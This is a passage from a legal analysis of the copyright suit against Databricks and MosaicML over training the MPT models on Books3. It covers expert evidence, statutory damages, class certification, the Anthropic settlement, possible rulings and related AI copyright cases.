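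Timing may be a bigger problem in the Mosaic case. Under Judge Breyer's December timetable, expert discovery closed on 11 May 2026, but the study uses sales data up to 29 June, so an expert report that met the deadline could not have included the finished results. The publishers quote the study in their August amicus brief, and Judge Breyer could read the study as general background about the book market. But to prove a disputed fact with it, the authors would normally need testimony from a qualified witness whom the companies can question.

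### When a judge can exclude an expert

Federal judges decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough to use. The test is named after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision in a case over a morning-sickness drug, and is now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering the expert must show that the following are all more likely than not:

- The expert has relevant knowledge or experience that will help decide a question in the case.
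- The testimony rests on enough facts or data.
- The expert used reliable methods.
- The expert applied those methods reliably to the facts.

*Daubert* suggests asking whether anyone can test the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. These questions suit a laboratory test better than an opinion based on years in an industry, so judges adapt them. The judge does not have to agree with the expert to admit the testimony. If the method is reasonable, the other side is supposed to challenge a debatable conclusion through cross-examination and its own witnesses.

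The testimony also has to fit the question. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the opinion is too great. The Amazon study could support an opinion that AI-written novels reduce earnings in self-published romance, but not that StoryWriter reduced O'Nan's earnings, because the researchers did not identify the models behind the books and O'Nan was not among the authors they studied.

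The motions Judge Breyer will hear on 18 December concern two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. The motions are docket entries 308 and 310, so the parties filed them in late June, just before the summary judgment motions. The hearing notice, as PayAuthors describes it, does not show which side called either witness, what they would testify about, or why the other side objects.

In New York, the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) cites a declaration by a witness named Shan in its account of how OpenAI downloaded books. If this is the same person, Shan is probably a technical expert for the Mosaic authors whose testimony the companies want to exclude. Excluding it would then affect the evidence on copying more than the evidence on lost sales. There is no similar clue to Seeley's role.

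### What a license might have been worth

The publishers cite a market-research company's estimate that AI training data is worth $7.47 billion now and will be worth $52.4 billion in about a decade. They present this as the value of the licensing market, but the report's title describes a market for training datasets. The estimate gives almost no information about novels, because it covers images, video and audio as well as text, for industries including carmaking, banking and health care. It is also a sales forecast rather than a count of deals.

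Actual deals are better evidence. The publishers cite one report that puts News Corp's agreement with Meta at $150 million and another that describes "six-figure" deals through a licensing platform run by the data company Snowflake. News Corp's deal shows that text can be worth a lot to an AI company, but up-to-date news is useful to a chatbot in ways that a twenty-year-old novel is not.

The publishers' most relevant example is Microsoft's agreement with HarperCollins, reported in November 2024, because HarperCollins publishes books. The agreement shows that a large AI company was willing to license books, but the brief gives no price, so it doesn't show what one of the plaintiffs might have earned.

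The Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes Matthew Sag's argument that licensing "does not scale", because too few owners control enough text to supply a whole training set. This is persuasive for web pages, which have millions of owners, but less so for trade fiction, where a few big publishers could negotiate for many authors at once if their contracts with those authors allowed it.

Price would still have been a problem for MosaicML. At an assumed $100 a book, licensing all of Books3 would have cost nearly $20 million, though the company could have licensed only the fiction it wanted for StoryWriter. Databricks, which announced a $188 billion valuation in July 2026, could afford much more, but it did not own MosaicML when MosaicML copied the books.

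### Whether the harm can be traced to the MPT models

The timing makes it hard to blame MosaicML's models for the surge in new books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's research, charts about 120,000 e-book releases a month in late 2022 and 140,000 to 150,000 through 2023. Most of the later rise to over 300,000 came when people already had much better models than MPT-7B. Releases were also growing before ChatGPT, though more slowly, so AI may not explain the entire increase.

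Suppose the invented novelist from the discussion of dilution did lose 500 sales a year because AI models were trained on copyrighted books. If the MPT models produced one in every thousand AI novels on the market, MosaicML's share of the loss would be half a sale a year. The true proportion is unknown, but people choosing a model to write a novel today have little reason to pick one from 2023, so future harm from these models is even less likely than past harm.

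The authors' argument is much stronger if Judge Breyer considers the effect of widespread copying, as *Campbell* requires. The Amazon study then becomes relevant, because it measures the combined effect of all developers' models.

But the study does not compare models trained with and without copyrighted books, so it can't show how much of the revenue loss the copying caused and how much AI would have caused without it.

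Databricks may have better evidence on this point than anyone has published. It may have run an ablation study while developing DBRX, comparing test models trained with and without the books. If the books greatly improved the model, that would help the authors argue that copying makes AI a stronger competitor, while a negligible improvement would help the companies. Either result would be only a partial answer, because developers often score such tests on questions and puzzles, not on whether anyone would pay to read the model's fiction.

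The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites MIT research suggesting that the more data a model is trained on, the less any one example affects its output. The study was about images, but the principle probably applies to novels too, which supports the industry groups' argument that copying any single book makes no noticeable difference.

There is decent evidence that AI-written books are reducing what new self-published novelists earn, but little public evidence that they are hurting the five plaintiffs, and none that the MPT models are responsible. The companies must prove fair use. The age of their models is a good argument that those models alone did no noticeable damage, but it doesn't answer the argument about widespread copying. To answer that, the companies need evidence that the market for novels like the plaintiffs' would hold up even if every developer trained on pirated books. Their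 best public support is Reimers and Waldfogel's finding on established authors.

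## What each possible ruling would lead to

Judge Breyer's ruling on the June motions will probably not end the case, whichever side he favors. He has not certified a class, and the claims about copying by third parties fall outside the motions. But the ruling will greatly affect how much the companies stand to lose, and it could lead to an appeal.

### If the authors win

If Judge Breyer holds that the downloads infringed and were not fair use, damages, willfulness and the contributory and inducement claims would remain for trial. Databricks and MosaicML wrote in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Scheduling Order* (2025) that the contributory claim centers on MosaicML allegedly giving copies of Books3 to third parties, and that the authors must prove those third parties infringed. A ruling about MosaicML's own downloads would not prove that, because a customer that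 trained a model might have its own fair use defense.

According to the Saveri Law Firm, the authors also want the court to bar further infringement and order the destruction, or another reasonable disposition, of works made in violation of their rights. An order to delete stored copies of Books3 would be easy to carry out. An order against the MPT models would achieve less, because people have already downloaded the weights millions of times.

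### How statutory damages work

A copyright owner can claim actual damages, which are its own losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying. For one novel in the training data of a free model, that may come to little more than the price of an e-book or a modest license fee. The owner can choose statutory damages instead, which require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets the range:

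| Type of infringement | Award per work |
|---|---|
| Innocent, if the infringer proves it had no reason to know | As little as $200 |
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 |
| Willful, if the owner proves it | $750 to $150,000 |

The jury picks an amount within the range. It makes one award per work, however many times the companies copied it, so the extra copies of *Ghost Walk* at Amazon and Oracle would not increase the number of awards. The authors might seek a second award per book for any copies that Databricks made on its own, since the statute treats infringers separately unless they are jointly liable.

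Books3 has about 196,000 titles, so the minimum for the whole dataset would be 196,000 × $750, or $147 million. The real number of eligible works would be smaller, for several reasons:

- **Registration:** Under section 412, an owner can get statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Books3 dates from 2020, so by April 2023 those three months had long passed for every book in it. In practice, the owner must have registered the book before MosaicML first copied it.
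- **Duplicates:** Two editions of one novel usually count as one work. So does a collection, even if it contains several novels.
- **Ownership:** Some books are in the public domain, and some owners will opt out or be unable to prove that they hold the rights.
- **The class:** Until Judge Breyer certifies one, only the five plaintiffs' books count.

Suppose that 5% of the titles are duplicates or in the public domain, that owners registered 60% of the rest in time, and that a tenth of those drop out. That leaves 196,000 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 100,000 works, for a minimum of $75 million. These percentages are assumptions, since nobody has published a count of the registered books in Books3.

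| Eligible works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196,000, every title in Books3 | $147 million | $5.9 billion | $29.4 billion |
| 100,000, as in the example | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| 5, one per plaintiff | $3,750 | $150,000 | $750,000 |

Each plaintiff has written more than one book, so the last row is too low, but the plaintiffs' awards would still be tiny compared with those for a class.

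The highest totals are unrealistic. Juries rarely have a reason to award the maximum for every work, and in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated phone calls, the Ninth Circuit held that a very large total of statutory damages can violate due process even when each award is lawful.

### Whether the copying was willful

Infringement is willful if the company knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. A finding of willfulness raises the maximum statutory damages but not the minimum, so a jury could find the copying willful and still award $750 a book.

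The public documentation of Books3 is good evidence that MosaicML knew, or should have known, that the books came from a pirate library. But willfulness depends on whether MosaicML knew the copying was unlawful, and by April 2023 no court had ruled on training language models. Judge Chhabria later excused similar downloads by Meta, which makes it hard to call a belief in fair use reckless. The companies would have more trouble defending any copies they made after October 2023, when Hugging Face removed Books3 over reported infringement.

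The companies probably cannot rely on the $200 minimum for innocent infringement. The Copyright Act gives no weight to a claim of innocence if the published copies available to the infringer carried a copyright notice, as most novels do. The companies might argue that converting the books to plain text removed the notices.

### From five authors to a class

To certify a class for damages, Judge Breyer would have to find, among other things, that the questions the owners share outweigh those that differ from book to book. The owners all share the question of whether MosaicML downloaded Books3, but who owns each book and when that person registered it must be answered separately for each book. The companies have denied the authors' class allegations and denied knowing how many people the proposed class includes.

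In July 2025, Judge Alsup certified a class in *Bartz* for books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, so a class of book copyright owners is possible. He refused to include Books3, the dataset at issue here, because its files were harder to match to particular works. The Mosaic authors would need a reliable way to identify nearly 200,000 text files. Many e-books include a title page and an ISBN, so this may be more tedious than difficult.

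The reason for a ruling in the authors' favor could also affect whether a class is suitable. If the court ruled that the downloads infringed because they came from a pirate library, that reasoning would cover nearly every book in the set. If the authors won because AI-written novels were taking their readers, the companies could argue against a class on the ground that the harm differs between a new romance writer and an established literary novelist.

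Timing is another difficulty, because courts usually decide class certification before the merits. That order keeps other copyright owners from waiting to see who wins and joining only if the authors do. The companies gave up at least some of that protection when they asked the court to decide fair use first. They could still argue that they accepted the risk of losing their own motion, but never agreed to let owners who had risked nothing benefit if the authors won theirs.

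### What Anthropic paid

On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that it pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) called the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case. The judge rejected objections that the settlement was too small and, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), that the lawyers were getting too much.

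The price of $3,000 per book is about four times the statutory minimum. At that price, the companies would owe $300 million for 100,000 works or $588 million for every title in Books3, and Databricks could afford either amount.

The Mosaic authors have less leverage than the authors who sued Anthropic. Anthropic settled after losing on its pirated library, with a certified class and a trial approaching. Before the settlement, Husch Blackwell wrote that willful damages could exceed one trillion dollars, a figure that assumes an award for each of the seven million pirated copies. At $150,000 each, the 482,000 works in the settlement would have come to about $72 billion, still far more than Anthropic could safely risk. Databricks and MosaicML have not lost a ruling on fair use, and their case has no certified class or trial date.

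Eligibility rules can also greatly reduce a claim, as when Anthropic's seven million copies came down to 482,000 works, or about 7%. If the same share of Books3 qualified, about 13,500 works would remain, and minimum damages would be about $10 million. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic combined two large collections with many duplicates, foreign books and academic works, while Books3 came from a smaller English-language collection.

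### If the companies win

If Judge Breyer finds that all the copying behind the MPT models was fair use, the direct claim against MosaicML and any claim that Databricks is vicariously liable for that copying would end. The DBRX claim could survive. The claims about third parties could also survive, although the companies would argue that their customers trained models for equally fair purposes.

Without a certified class, the ruling would bind only the five plaintiffs, as Judge Chhabria's decision for Meta affected only the authors in that case. Other novelists in Books3 could still sue MosaicML. They would usually have three years to do so, but a proposed class action pauses that deadline for the people it would cover. About eleven months passed between the April 2023 downloads and the first complaint, so they would probably have around two years left once the pause ended. Few would sue,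 since a lawsuit costs far more than one novelist is likely to recover.

*Kadrey* gives some idea of what might follow. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* explains that the fair use ruling also defeated a separate claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But the claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books survived. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey, Meta disagree on how to proceed* (2025) reports that Meta wanted to pause that claim and let the authors appeal the rest, while the authors wanted more evidence on the uploads. A year later the case was still in the trial court. In July 2026, the law professor Jorge Contreras listed it as having a trial scheduled on the remaining issues.

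### If the judge splits the ruling

Judge Breyer could follow *Bartz* and excuse the training but not the downloads, or he could excuse MPT-7B and MPT-30B but not StoryWriter.

Either split ruling could cost the companies nearly as much as losing completely, because statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not on the number of infringing acts or models. If downloading a novel infringed its copyright, the owner can seek up to $30,000 for it, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful, even if everything MosaicML did with the file afterwards was lawful. A jury could award less because the training was fair, but no less than $750 per work for ordinary infringement.

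A ruling against StoryWriter alone would limit the works covered to the fiction that MosaicML selected from Books3. The five plaintiffs would lose little because they are novelists, but the non-fiction authors in the proposed class could lose their claims entirely.

A split ruling that judged each act separately would disrupt AI developers in general much less than a ruling against training, because they could keep training on books if they bought copies, as Anthropic did. A ruling against StoryWriter would mainly threaten models built to produce the same kind of work as their training data.

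A judge can also grant summary judgment on only some of the works in dispute, as Judge Bibas did with some of the headnotes in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* notes that he left thousands of other headnotes for trial, along with other editorial content and Westlaw's system for classifying legal topics. Judge Breyer could rule on the books with clear registration and ownership records and leave the others for a jury.

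### If both motions fail

If Judge Breyer denies both motions, the whole case moves toward trial. He would probably take up class certification first, since the schedule postponed it only until after the fair use motions. At trial, the jury would settle disputed facts, such as why MosaicML kept the files, and Judge Breyer would then rule on fair use. The jury would consider damages only if that defense failed.

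This outcome would pressure both sides to settle. If Judge Breyer certified a class, the companies could owe hundreds of millions of dollars or more in damages. Without a class, the authors' lawyers would have to pay for a long technical trial to recover damages on a small number of books. I think certification would affect the settlement amount more than what he had written about fair use.

### The Meta authors' failed attempt to appeal

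A federal appeals court normally hears a case only after final judgment, so neither side could immediately appeal a denial of both motions, or a win for the authors that left damages undecided. If one claim is finished, the judge can enter partial final judgment on it so that it can be appealed. The judge can also certify an early appeal under section 1292(b) of the federal judicial code if an important legal question is open to real disagreement and answering it could shorten the case. The Ninth Circuit must then agree to hear the appeal. The US District Court for the District of Arizona, quoting the Ninth Circuit, said these appeals are for "exceptional circumstances".

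In June 2026, the authors suing Meta asked Judge Chhabria to certify an interlocutory appeal to the Ninth Circuit on whether later AI training can excuse a download from a pirate library. They did not seek to appeal his finding that they lacked evidence of market dilution, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026).

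On 8 July, Judge Chhabria denied the Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal. In the order, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he called the issue difficult and acknowledged that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment in at least one of his Meta cases soon, and wanted the Ninth Circuit to receive the copyright questions together "as part of a tidy package".

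That package may reach the Ninth Circuit before anything from the Mosaic case does. Because *Bartz* settled, the Ninth Circuit will not review Judge Alsup's ruling on the pirated library, so an appellate ruling is now more likely to come from *Kadrey*. Judge Breyer would have to follow it. He could also change his ruling at any time before final judgment, so a win for either side in December or early 2027 might not last. For example, if he ruled for the authors and the Ninth Circuit then agreed with Judge Chhabria about downloads, a damages trial over the downloads might never take place.

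### The music publishers and the OpenAI plaintiffs

Judge Eumi Lee, in the same district, has been considering similar motions in *Concord v. Anthropic*. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked for partial summary judgment in March 2026 over the lyrics to 499 songs. They argue that Anthropic infringed both by training Claude on the lyrics and through Claude's outputs.

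Anthropic cross-moved for summary judgment in April, relying on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic also quoted Universal's statement to investors in March that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes Judge Lee as open to Anthropic's defense at a hearing on 21 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue. She does not appear to have ruled yet.

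A ruling from Judge Lee would not bind Judge Breyer, but he would probably read it closely. Her views on the purpose of training and on dilution could influence him. She may have less to say about pirated sources, because Anthropic says it got the lyrics from ordinary web text. Her concern with Claude's outputs also has no close parallel in the Mosaic motions, where the companies say nobody can extract the plaintiffs' books.

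The other large dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked for summary judgment in September 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Judge Stein allowed 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. The parties' final written arguments were due the same day, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Judge Stein had not decided the motions when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

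Appeals from Judge Stein's rulings go to the Second Circuit, whose decisions do not bind courts in California. But if the Second and Ninth Circuits disagreed about AI training, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take a case, and its decision would bind courts in both circuits.
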